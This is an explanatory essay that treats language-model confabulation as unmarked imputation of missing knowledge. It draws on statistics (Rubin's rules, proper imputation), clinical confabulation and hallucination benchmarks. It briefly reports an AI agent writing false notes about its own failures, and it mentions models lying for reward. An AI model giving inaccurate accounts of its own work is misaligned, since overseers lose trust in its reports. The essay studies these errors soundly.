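# Confabulation in Language Models as Improper Imputation of Missing Knowledge

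## Missing values, filled-in values and how a language model answers

A language model confabulates when it invents a specific detail, such as a date, title or name, and states it as fact, although it lacks or cannot reach the information needed to determine the correct answer. In statistics, imputation means replacing a missing value with a constructed one. Statisticians have argued since the 1930s about when a filled-in value is safe to use, and some of their conclusions may apply to a chatbot that fills a gap in its knowledge.

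Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, has tested chatbots on his own dissertation. In May 2025, he and his colleagues asked three of them for its title, with no web search (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and years were wrong (the dissertation dates from 2001). OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), describes a single chatbot that gave three different wrong titles.

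The paper's birthday test is cleaner because the team asked one model the same question several times. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. Any one of those dates, seen alone, looks like a fact the model had learned.

### A table with gaps

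Statistical software often behaves differently. Stef van Buuren, a statistician at Utrecht University, opens the textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* (2018) with an example (section 1.1). The mean of 1, 2 and 4 is 2.33. If the 4 is missing, the software returns "NA", for "not available". If the user sets it to drop the missing entry, it returns 1.5, which is the mean of 1 and 2 rather than of all three numbers.

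A slightly larger case is enough to introduce the notation. Suppose a growth study records the sex and body weight of six 15-year-olds, and two of the weights are missing:

| Child | Sex | Weight (kg) | R for weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | boy | 58 | 1 |
| 2 | boy | 66 | 1 |
| 3 | boy | missing | 0 |
| 4 | girl | 50 | 1 |
| 5 | girl | 54 | 1 |
| 6 | girl | missing | 0 |

Y stands for the complete data, including the entries that nobody recorded. The observed part, Y_obs, consists here of six sexes and four weights. The missing part, Y_mis, consists of two weights. The response indicator, R, is a second table of the same shape, with a 1 wherever Y has an observed value and a 0 wherever the value is missing. (The last column above is the part of R that belongs to weight. The part for sex would be all ones.)

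This notation relies on two assumptions, which the textbook explains in *2.2 Concepts in incomplete data*. The first is that the missing values exist. Children 3 and 6 do weigh something, but a dead patient's quality of life is undefined, so it makes little sense to impute it. The second is that the analyst knows which values are missing, and this can fail even in ordinary data. If a questionnaire asks people to tick every disease they have had, an empty box may mean "no" or that the person skipped the question, and the analyst can't tell which from the data.

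The easiest way to deal with the gaps is to delete every incomplete row. In the growth study this leaves four children with a mean weight of 57 kg. Deletion wastes data and can change the sample without the analyst noticing. Van Buuren predicts ozone from wind speed using air-quality measurements for 153 days, but 37 of those days are dropped because their ozone readings are missing. Adding solar radiation to the model raises the number of dropped days to 42, so the two models describe different sets of days. Several major software packages delete such rows by default, without an error message. It is rarely possible to tell from published data what happened to the missing values, since only 13 of the 510 datasets in one collection contained a code for them.

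Deleting incomplete rows does more harm when they differ from the complete ones. Quanta Magazine's *When Data Is Missing, Scientists Guess. Then Guess Again* gives the example of a blood-pressure trial in which patients who see little improvement stop turning up. Analyzing only the patients who stayed makes the drug look better than it is.

The alternative is to fill the gaps. Child 3 could get the average of the observed boys, 62 kg, and child 6 the average of the observed girls, 52 kg. The mean is still 57 kg, but its standard error (the usual measure of how far a sample mean is likely to lie from the true one) drops from about 3.4 kg to about 2.5 kg, even though no more children have been weighed. As van Buuren explains in *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions*, the standard calculations don't distinguish observed from imputed data, so they treat the two guesses as measurements. An analyst who receives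 the completed table without R can't tell which weights to distrust.

Mapmakers once had much the same choice. *2.1 Historic overview*, also from the textbook, mentions a European world map of 1459 that shows fictitious continents in unexplored places. A century later, maps left large white areas behind the coastlines, so explorers could see where to go.

### Rubin's proposal

The first statistical method for filling a gap included a small adjustment for the fact that the value was made up. In 1930 Allan and Wishart published formulas for estimating a single missing observation. They advised analysts to insert the estimate and then deduct one degree of freedom, as if the sample were one observation smaller. Later practice was often less careful. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (Li and Mealli, 2014), the statistician described the field before his own work as "extremely ad hoc". Researchers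 compared filling methods in particular situations, and Rubin kept finding counterexamples.

The US Census Bureau filled in missing incomes in a large population survey with a "hot deck", a procedure that copies the answer of a similar respondent. In 1977 Fritz Scheuren, who was working on a joint project of the Bureau and the Social Security Administration, saw that this procedure could not give the correct variance for the results, and asked Rubin what to do instead. Rubin proposed filling each gap several times with random draws from a distribution of plausible values. This produces several complete tables, perhaps five, that have the same observed entries but different filled-in ones. The analyst runs the same analysis on each table and pools the results using rules that Rubin published later.

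The differences between the tables show how uncertain a missing value is, which is lost when the value is filled in only once. In *1.4 Multiple imputation in a nutshell*, van Buuren imagines a disability survey in which a respondent can walk but has skipped the question about getting up from a chair. Nearly every draw will be "yes", so the tables will rarely differ on that answer. If a woman's height is missing and the data contain nothing else about her, the draws will range widely.

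Filling in every missing value with the best guess can lead to wrong conclusions, though many scientists at first questioned using anything else. In the growth study, the best guess for each unweighed child may well be the group average. But the unweighed children are unlikely to all weigh exactly that much, so if the average is filled in for each of them, any conclusion that depends on the spread of weights will be wrong.

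The economist Charles Manski raises a deeper objection, which applies to both single and multiple imputation. In *Inference with Imputed Data*, Manski (2022) calls the attraction of imputation "the allure of making stuff up". Pooled results are sound only if the draws come from a distribution close to the real distribution of the missing values, and analysts rarely have good reason to believe they do. Manski quotes a document on the Census Bureau's housing survey, in which the Bureau concedes that it copies most missing answers from similar households and does not know how close the copies are to the truth. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it will matter for language models too, because drawing many times from a bad model shows how widely its guesses vary but not how far they are from the facts.

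### How a language model answers

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the text is finished. The program usually samples, meaning it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same model can give three different birthdays when asked the same question three times.

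A setting called temperature, written T, controls how random the picks are. The model gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Say that three months are in the running for a birthday, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the same scores give 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches zero the leading month wins every time, and above 1 the probabilities even out. So a low temperature makes a model's answers agree with one another, and it does this without adding any information about the birthday.

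The information for an answer can come from the model's weights or from the prompt. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output. They are set by training on a very large body of text, and the model can usually retrieve a fact from them if many documents repeat it. Everything else has to come from the prompt, which contains the question and any documents, search results or earlier messages that accompany it. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) reports an experiment on incomplete prompts in which GPT-4o mini answered questions about Super Bowl 50, an American football final, with and without a passage that contained the answers. Asked which team had represented the American Football Conference, the model answered "Denver Broncos" either way, so the weights were enough. Asked for the theme of the event, it gave the correct "Golden anniversary" with the passage, but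 without it invented answers such as "Legacy Game" and "Celebration of Champions".

A language model always outputs something, because its probabilities for the next token add up to one whether or not the fact is available. The calculation has no equivalent of NA. A model can output "I don't know", but those words are ordinary tokens, and they appear only if training has made them likely at that point.

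Kalai and colleagues trace confabulation to the fitting of a model to the distribution of language, in which spelling follows patterns that a model can learn and birthdays do not. They reject the explanation that word-by-word generation forces a model that has begun a sentence with "Adam Kalai was born on" to make up a date. Human speakers also produce one word at a time, and a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood. OpenAI's published figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, also suggest that how much a model guesses can be adjusted. The company's o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of the questions, and the later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, with almost the same share of correct answers.

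### An imputation without a mark

The comparison suggests that a confabulated answer resembles a single, unmarked imputation. The prompt and whatever the model can retrieve from its weights correspond to Y_obs, and the fact in question corresponds to Y_mis. The model draws one value, such as "15 June", from a distribution of plausible ones and writes it in the same form as a date from a birth certificate, with no R to show that it was filled in. The reader then counts it as an observation, as a statistics package does with the imputed values in a completed table.

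The person who fills in a table starts with R and may discard it afterwards. A language model receives no list of the facts it lacks, so its situation is closer to that of the questionnaire with the empty boxes. Whether something inside the model serves the same function as R has to be tested by experiment.

To van Buuren's knowledge, nobody had connected multiple imputation with the uncertainty of language models before van Buuren's paper of May 2026. The paper treats a model that answers from an incomplete prompt as an "implicit imputer" and tests whether its repeated answers spread out as the prompt loses information. Other researchers use language models to fill in tables, where the missing values are visible from the start. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026), for instance, tests eleven imputation methods, five of them language models, on data with up to 20% of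 the values missing.

The comparison is useful only if it helps answer questions that "the model made it up" leaves open, such as what is missing and how the uncertainty reaches the reader. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates information that was absent from the training data from information that was present but that the model learned poorly. Only the absent information is missing in the same sense as a value in the growth table. Three different birthdays for the same person show that the model had no firm answer, but most users ask once and see one date.

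The reason a value is missing can be evidence about that value. If heavier children avoid the scales, the average recorded weight is a bad guess for a child who wasn't weighed. Unrecorded facts may likewise differ from recorded ones.

According to Rubin (1996), in *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years*, multiple imputation was meant for public databases, where one party fills in the missing values and other people, who usually have only standard software, analyse the result. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday is in the position of those other people but has much less to work with. They get a single filled-in value, without the missingness indicator R or any view of the data behind it.

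## Which errors are confabulations, and what is missing behind them

Doctors used the word "confabulation" long before computer scientists did. In the clinical sense, which *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* follows, a patient produces false memories without meaning to deceive anyone, feels sure of them, and resists correction. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has memory impairments after frontal brain damage. Henry said he had been married for four months, though it had been thirty years. When someone asked how he could have four children after four months, he said he had adopted them, which was also false. He had no reliable memories, so he filled in something plausible and believed it.

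Language-model researchers adopted the word "confabulation" partly because "hallucination" suggests that a program has sensory experiences. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, quote several definitions, including one in which a model fills gaps in its information with plausible-sounding words. That definition is hard to apply because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked the information. Two groups of researchers have proposed definitions based only on patterns in a model's answers, but the same error can count as a confabulation under one definition and not under the other.

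### Arbitrary errors and stubborn errors

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call an answer a confabulation if it is wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even with identical instructions. They exclude lies in pursuit of a reward, systematic failures of reasoning, and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them, such as common misconceptions.

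In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim and colleagues take almost the opposite approach. They call a wrong answer a confabulation only if the model keeps getting the question wrong when they rephrase it, vary the instruction and change decoding settings such as temperature, all without adding hints. If any attempt produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two" even though they know that it was Noah's ark. If no attempt produces the right answer but the model responds "I don't know" at least once, they label the error "expressed uncertainty" instead of confabulation.

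Suppose a model answers G12D, which is wrong, and on a second run answers G12C, which is right. Farquhar and colleagues would call the first answer a confabulation. Under the re-elicitation test it is a semantic illusion, because the model gave the right answer without any new information. A misconception that the model repeats in every phrasing is a confabulation under the re-elicitation test, but Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude such errors. Neither paper works through the other's cases, although Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both. The three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would probably count as confabulations under either definition.

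As the sotorasib case shows, a model's answers can change from sample to sample even when it has access to the right one. Some researchers conflate this variation with missing knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for instance, defines confabulation as answering without enough knowledge and treats changing answers as the result.

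The re-elicitation test seems to fit a missing-value account better, because it is at least meant to detect whether the information is there. How much the answers vary depends on how the gap is filled. A statistician who fills every gap with the group average gets the same number each time, though it is still imputed. Similarly, a model sampled at a temperature near zero gives much the same answer each time, even when it is filling a gap.

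But imputation doesn't fit every case. A model that has learned a popular falsehood has a wrong value rather than a missing one, which a statistician would call measurement error, and the re-elicitation test can't separate the two cases. Other uses of the word "confabulation" fit even less well. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) applies "memory confabulation" to AI agents that write false notes about their own failures and then act on them. One agent, whose task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, wrote fourteen notes about a tomato and a microwave. The correct task was in its prompt at every attempt, so nothing was missing, and imputation does little to explain the error.

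### Do patients fill gaps?

Clinicians have explained confabulation as patients' attempt to fill gaps in their memory, perhaps out of embarrassment. There is little evidence for this explanation, although DSM-IV, the 1994 edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, included gap-filling in its definition of confabulation.

Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, asked amnesic patients about things that don't exist, to be certain that the patients had a gap in their knowledge. They gave fifteen of the sixteen patients in their study a questionnaire that mixed fifteen real questions ("Who is Prince Charles?") with fifteen fake ones ("Who is Princess Lolita?", "What is a water-cove?"). The patients who confabulated were no more likely than the others to answer the fake questions.

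Six of the sixteen acted on their confabulations. One woman packed her suitcase and told a nurse that she had to look after her little boy, though all her children were adults. Trouble with the order of their memories distinguished these six from the rest. In a picture test with two runs, they confused what they had seen in the current run with what they had seen before. A different error, producing false words when recalling a list, was associated with better verbal learning and fluency. Schnider's team suggest that such words are a side effect of searching harder in a poor memory.

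*Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) later gave gap-filling some support. It used the same kind of questionnaire in a study of 29 amnesic patients. "Momentary" confabulations, the false statements that patients make in reply to questions, were associated with a tendency to answer fake questions, with poor mental flexibility, and with one measure of confusing past and present. But few patients filled gaps. Of the 25 with a score on the questionnaire, 20 answered none of the fake questions, and the highest score was five out of fifteen. In a review of this work, *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) concludes that gap-filling explains some momentary confabulations but not the kind that patients act on.

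Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, trace confabulation instead to a distorted sense of one's own past, present and future. In their view, most confabulations are habits or repeated events that the patient mistakes for a single occasion. They describe a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder common among heavy drinkers. She told her doctor that her illness had begun with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school and that her mother had called the doctor. Only her age made the story implausible. According to Schnider (2003), some confabulators have no memory gap to fill.

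Some evidence does support gap-filling. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient who, like an earlier one, confabulated unusually often on questions about past events to which the right answer is "I don't know". All these samples are small. Still, gap-filling is a poor general account of human confabulation, and using the word for language models is no reason to assume that gap-filling explains their errors. Schnider's fake questions are more useful for studying language models, and a recent benchmark includes tens of thousands of questions of the same kind.

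### Asking the same question thirty ways

Kim and colleagues took factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They put them to two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without documents or search. Each question had thirty paraphrases. The team combined these with five decoding settings and three instructions, all of which demanded an answer and nothing else. In a second scheme they added a fourth instruction, which asked for the most likely answer but invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The questions that a model had first answered wrongly then divided as follows:

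| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Semantic illusions were the largest group in both schemes, so for most of the errors the models did produce the right answer at some point, though not often. For the median question of this type, Gemma produced it for 17% of the paraphrases and Llama for 13%.

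Confabulations fell from 0.36 to 0.04. Many of them seem to have come from the instruction to give only an answer, which works like a survey form without a "don't know" box. But a question no longer counts as a confabulation if a model expresses doubt even once under any of the tested conditions. The result therefore shows that the models could express doubt about nearly all of these questions, but not that they would do so for an ordinary user.

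The team then ran fourteen published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each only the original question. Seven of the methods look for signs of uncertainty. Under the answer-only instructions, these seven missed about a third of both the confabulations and the semantic illusions. They missed an average of 50.4% of the few confabulations that remained when the model was invited to say "I don't know", though the rate varied widely between methods (a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points). They also gave their highest scores to answers that openly expressed doubt, which can be recognized without a detector.

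Methods that rely on doubt expressed in words did worst on confabulations, as one would expect, since a confident invention expresses no doubt. Methods that read the model's internal states did best on them, and even caught confabulations more often than semantic illusions. Correcting the errors was harder than finding them. Methods that bring in outside knowledge fixed about 20% of confabulations, and most of the others fixed almost none. Kim's team suspect that the outside material often lacked the missing fact.

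About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as thirty. Further paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the team treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model can't reach. This reasoning overlooks lucky guesses. Suppose that a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and someone asks it for the month. If it picks one of the twelve months at random each time, the chance that it hits the right one at least once in thirty independent tries is

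1 − (11/12)^30 ≈ 0.93

and the test will almost certainly record a semantic illusion, as if the model had known the month all along. For the full date the chance is only about 8%. The team did check that their paraphrases gave no hints, but that doesn't rule out luck. So for questions with few possible answers, the test may well undercount the gaps.

An answer can be correct and still be a guess. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that a confabulated memory can be true, because a memory is confabulated when it lacks a proper causal link to the past. Likewise, if a statistician fills in 62 kg for an unweighed child who happens to weigh 62 kg, the value is still imputed. Researchers concentrate on false answers because they can count those.

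### Where the information is missing from

"The model doesn't know" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

| What is wrong | Example | What could supply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The weights hold the fact, but the model fails to retrieve it | The target of sotorasib, on the runs that go wrong | Another phrasing or another try |
| The fact is absent from the weights | The singer of a song that came out after training ended | A search or a document |
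| The fact is absent from the prompt | The body weight of the patient whose dose the user wants to know | The user |
| Nobody ever recorded the fact | The day on which Shakespeare was born | Indirect evidence, up to a point |
| There is no such fact | The date of the "Battle for Wagner" | Nothing |

When a model fails to retrieve a fact it has stored, nothing is missing in the statistician's sense, so there is no need to impute it. The re-elicitation test aims to identify these cases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that when a model never produces a fact, the test can't tell whether the fact was absent from the training data or is stored but inaccessible. They use one label for both, which is reasonable because the user needs an outside source either way. Facts that are rare in the training data are especially likely to get this label, for reasons related to calibration.

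The test would also label a guess about a patient's weight a confabulation, but neither retraining nor a web search would help, and the person who typed the question probably knows the number. Kim's experiments leave out such cases because every question in them is complete, whereas van Buuren studies this kind of gap in experiments with incomplete prompts.

Shakespeare's birthday is the closest example on the list to a classic imputation problem. Like the unweighed child's weight, the value exists but nobody wrote it down. The parish register dates his baptism to 26 April 1564, so he was most likely born a few days earlier. A model that answers "23 April" has made a reasonable imputation but hasn't marked it as one. If it adds that the date is a traditional guess based on the baptism, the answer is good.

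### Values that do not exist

Imputation assumes that the missing value exists. Database designers and medical statisticians have both had to deal with gaps where it doesn't.

Edgar Codd, the computer scientist who devised the relational database, proposed in 1986 that databases use two marks for empty cells. One means that the value applies but is unknown, like the birth date of an employee who hasn't supplied it. The other means that the value doesn't apply, like the sales commission of an employee who isn't in sales. SQL, the standard database language, uses a single NULL for both, so a program can't determine from a NULL whether there is a missing value to look for.

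Medical statisticians know the problem as "truncation by death": a trial measures quality of life after a year, and the patients who have died by then have none to measure. Leaving the dead out doesn't solve the problem, since a drug that keeps very frail patients alive can lower the average among survivors without harming anyone. Rubin and others proposed changing the question. They compare the treatments only among patients who would have survived under either one, for whom both outcomes exist. (Working out who those patients are requires further assumptions.)

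So a value that doesn't exist can't be imputed, or at least no imputation of it can be right. Statisticians judge a method by how close its results come to those from the complete data, and here no complete data exist for comparison. What an analyst can impute is whether the value exists. Write E = 1 if a thing exists and E = 0 if it doesn't. Draws that respect the uncertainty about existence would then follow

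P(answer is y) = P(E = 1) × P(y | E = 1)

P(answer is "no such thing") = P(E = 0)

If the evidence gives a battle a 5% chance of having happened, 19 out of 20 draws should be "there was no such battle" and one should be a date. Someone who asks "When did the Battle for Wagner take place?" assumes that the battle happened (E = 1). A model that conditions on this assumption draws only dates, even though its distribution of dates for battles that did happen may be sensible.

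*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) suggests that language models sometimes treat made-up terms as real. The benchmark contains 62,411 terms and names that Jung and Gonen made by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash". They kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Another language model judged the answers, counting anything other than an abstention as a hallucination. Across the six models tested on the full benchmark, the hallucination rate was 16.2% when they were asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant.

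For some models the difference is much larger. On a sample of about a thousand invented terms, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, at its low reasoning setting, accepted 4% as real when asked directly but explained the meaning of 55%. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, accepted 6% and explained 42%. We would expect roughly this pattern if the wording of the question fixes E at 1. However, a model that tended to say "no" to any odd phrase would also do well on the direct question. The two models that abstained most on the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also abstained more than most models on common, real things.

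Gemma 3 12B explained about 87% of the invented terms, whereas most of the amnesic patients answered none of the fake questions. The comparison is loose because the questions and scoring differ. Still, the gap-filling theory describes this model rather well, although it does badly for the patients it was meant to explain.

Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion version. Specialist training gave mixed results. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated much less than the general one on invented medical terms, but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated more on invented legal ones. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained false or invented information about related things.

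Jung and Gonen's most useful result for the missing-value account may be their comparison of invented terms with rare but real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention rates on invented terms correlated strongly with those on rare terms (0.78) and only weakly with those on common terms (0.31). The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare terms. Jung and Gonen welcome this because it means invented terms can stand in for rare ones in tests. It also suggests that the models, like SQL, have something closer to one null than to Codd's two. A model should search for information about a rare disease but tell the user when a disease is invented. If it treats the two alike, it will sometimes tell a patient that a real diagnosis doesn't exist.

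The label "non-existent" doesn't quite fit some of the items. A web search found that 4.6% of a checked sample did exist, though removing them didn't change the findings. Others have a meaning that a reader can work out. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis a real condition, so a model that explains "levamisole dermatitis" as a skin reaction to the drug hasn't invented much. But a model has to invent a date and place for the Delta Air train crash, which Gemma 3 12B described as the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

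### A response indicator inside the model

If models can often tell that a term is unfamiliar, there should be some trace of this in their internal activity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate components, few of which are active at once. Some components were active when the model read the name of a well-known entity, and others when it read a name it couldn't recognise. The components that did this across types of entity, rather than only for songs or only for cities, were mostly in the network's middle layers.

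As a check, the team tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" components were more active on these and the "known" components less, though some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway. When the researchers artificially turned up an "unknown" component, the model refused questions about people and things it knew. When they turned up a "known" component, it made up facts about entities it would otherwise have refused to answer questions about.

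*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that represent "can't answer" are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model answers "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan's sport, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers activated the components that represent known names by hand, the model named a sport for Batkin as well.

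The mechanism also fails without interference. When the team asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't give the title of a paper he wrote.

These components work somewhat like the response indicator R, which records whether each value in a table was observed. R has an entry for every cell, so in the table of schoolchildren's weights, child 3 has a 1 for sex and a 0 for weight. The Karpathy error suggests that a signal that responds to names is closer to having one entry per row. Child 3 is in the table, so the whole row counts as known, and the missing weight is filled in as if someone had measured it. On this reading, the riskiest questions are about obscure details of well-known people. A completely unknown name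 should be safer, because it leaves the refusal in place.

The reading may also explain some of the PhantomBench results. The familiar string "Delta Air" might be enough to trigger a "known" signal for a crash that never happened. Jung and Gonen measured only what the models wrote, so this is a guess.

The 2026 results on detectors also fit the idea of an internal indicator. If the model's internal activity carries some record of what it knows, and the text of a confident answer doesn't, then methods that read the activity should have the advantage in detecting confabulations, which is what Kim and colleagues found. They tested four such methods on two small models, and their results don't show that the methods were picking up the same components as the earlier studies. The finding is also not yet much use to chatbot users, who see the text but not the activity.

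## Single, multiple and proper imputation

The method an analyst uses to fill gaps in data can change the results. In *Ad-hoc solutions*, van Buuren tests several methods on air-quality data in which 37 of 153 days have no ozone reading. On the days with a reading, ozone has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the readings spread around their mean) of 33 and a correlation of 0.35 with solar radiation. Van Buuren checks how each method affects both numbers.

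Filling all 37 gaps with the mean lowers the standard deviation to 28.7 and the correlation to 0.30, because a quarter of the days now have the same ozone level whatever the weather. Regression imputation, a more refined method, fits a line that predicts ozone from solar radiation and fills each gap with the value on that line. Each value is the most likely one under the model, but together the values vary too little, with a standard deviation of about 12, because they include only the variation in ozone that solar radiation explains. The correlation in the whole table rises to 0.39. Van Buuren considers this method "probably the most dangerous" of the quick fixes, since it makes relationships look stronger than they are.

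A third method adds random noise to each prediction, with the same scatter that the real readings have around the line. Each individual guess gets worse, but the completed data now have about the right spread and correlation. (In van Buuren's run one day also got a negative amount of ozone, because a straight line is a poor model of these data.)

Adding noise doesn't correct the standard error, though. Software divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of days, and once the gaps are filled it counts 153 days instead of 116. In the table below, the standard errors and the figures marked "about" are calculated from van Buuren's numbers, assuming the readings went missing at random.

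| Treatment of the gaps | Standard deviation of ozone | Correlation with solar radiation | Stated standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the 37 days | 33 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| Fill with the mean | 28.7 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Fill with the prediction | about 29 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Fill once with prediction plus noise | about 33 | about 0.35 | 2.7 |
| Multiple imputation | about 33 | about 0.35 | 3.0 |

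Multiple imputation barely improves on leaving out the days with missing ozone readings. This is the right result, because the only information about the missing readings was how sunny those days were, and sunshine predicts ozone weakly.

### Rubin's rules

The 3.0 in the last row comes from the pooling rules that Rubin published for multiple imputation. Van Buuren's *Why and when multiple imputation works* sets them out. Let m be the number of completed datasets and Q the quantity of interest, such as an average weight. Dataset number l gives an estimate Q_l with a variance U_l, which is the square of the standard error that ordinary software would report for that dataset. Then

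Q̄ = (1/m) Σ Q_l

U = (1/m) Σ U_l

B = (1/(m − 1)) Σ (Q_l − Q̄)²

T = U + (1 + 1/m)B

The pooled estimate Q̄ is the average of the m estimates. The within-imputation variance U is the ordinary uncertainty that comes from studying a sample instead of the whole population, and it would be there even if nothing were missing. The between-imputation variance B measures how far the estimates differ from one dataset to the next. They differ only because the filled-in values do, so B is the uncertainty due to the gaps. T is the total variance, and its square root is the standard error to report. The extra B/m in T allows for having averaged a limited number of random draws. Finally, the share of the total variance that is due to missingness is

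λ = (1 + 1/m)B / T

Suppose that most of the weights are missing from a larger growth study. Five completed datasets put the average weight at 40, 46, 52, 44 and 58 kg, each with a variance of 9. The rules give

Q̄ = (40 + 46 + 52 + 44 + 58) / 5 = 48

U = 9

B = (64 + 4 + 16 + 16 + 100) / 4 = 50

T = 9 + 1.2 × 50 = 69

λ = 60 / 69 ≈ 0.87

The standard error is √69, or about 8.3 kg. A researcher who had filled the gaps only once would have reported √9, which is 3 kg. With the first dataset, the usual 95% interval would have run from about 34 to 46 kg, and with the fifth from about 52 to 64 kg. These two intervals don't even overlap, and neither researcher would have had any reason to suspect a problem. The pooled interval runs from about 27 to 69 kg. (It is wider than two standard errors on each side because five draws give only a rough estimate of B.)

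More draws would help only a little. If B stayed at 50, even an unlimited number of datasets would lower T only to 59 and the standard error to 7.7 kg, because more draws shrink only the B/m term. To get below that, the researcher needs information about the missing weights. Statisticians used to make do with three to ten imputations, but van Buuren now recommends more, for instance 50. He also warns that when λ is above 0.5, the result depends more on the imputation model than on the model used to analyze the data. Here λ is 0.87, so the average weight depends largely on the imputation model.

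### What makes an imputation proper

Rubin's rules give the right standard error only if the draws vary enough, and adding noise to a prediction isn't quite sufficient. Van Buuren's *How to generate multiple imputations* explains why, using records that a Mr. Whiteside kept of the gas consumption of his house in England and the temperature outside. The fitted line is

gas = 5.49 − 0.29 × temperature

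in thousands of cubic feet per week, with the temperature in °C. For a week at 5°C with no gas reading, the line predicts 4.04. Real weeks scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.86, so an analyst can add noise of that size and draw several values. But this treats 5.49, 0.29 and 0.86 as known, when they are estimates from a limited number of weeks. Other weeks would have given a slightly different line. So the analyst should first draw a new line from the range of lines that fit the data and then draw a noisy value around it, and do both afresh for every completed dataset.

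Van Buuren's *Imputation under the normal linear normal* tests the difference on 10,000 simulated datasets based on the same line. The aim was to recover the line's slope with half of the gas readings missing at random and each missing reading imputed five times. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true slope, so it should be about 95%.

| What varies between the imputations | Coverage | Average width of the interval |
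|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since each gap gets the predicted value | 65.2% | 0.114 |
| Noise | 90.8% | 0.226 |
| Noise and the fitted line | 95.1% | 0.314 |

All three methods estimated the slope correctly on average and differed only in how accurately their intervals reflected the uncertainty. When temperatures were missing instead of gas readings, filling in predictions also made the slope estimate wrong by 35%, and coverage fell to 36%.

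Rubin calls an imputation method "proper" if it leads to valid conclusions in a precise sense. Imagine that the complete sample Y stays the same, but that values go missing from it again and again by the same mechanism, so that only the response indicator R changes. Each time, the analyst makes a large number of imputations and pools the results. Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, gives the three essential conditions:

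E(Q̄ | Y) ≈ Q_com

E(U | Y) ≈ U_com

E(B | Y) ≈ Var(Q̄ | Y)

E is the average over all these patterns of missingness, and Q_com and U_com are the estimate and the variance that the complete sample would have given. So the pooled estimate and the within variance must match Q_com and U_com on average. The last condition is that B must match how much the pooled estimate varies when different values go missing.

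Sensible-looking methods tend to fail that last condition. The fitted model depends on which values happen to be missing, and a method that fixes the model at its best fit leaves this variation out of B. Copying the answers of randomly chosen respondents fails for the same reason, even if the analyst does it several times, because the pool of respondents also depends on chance.

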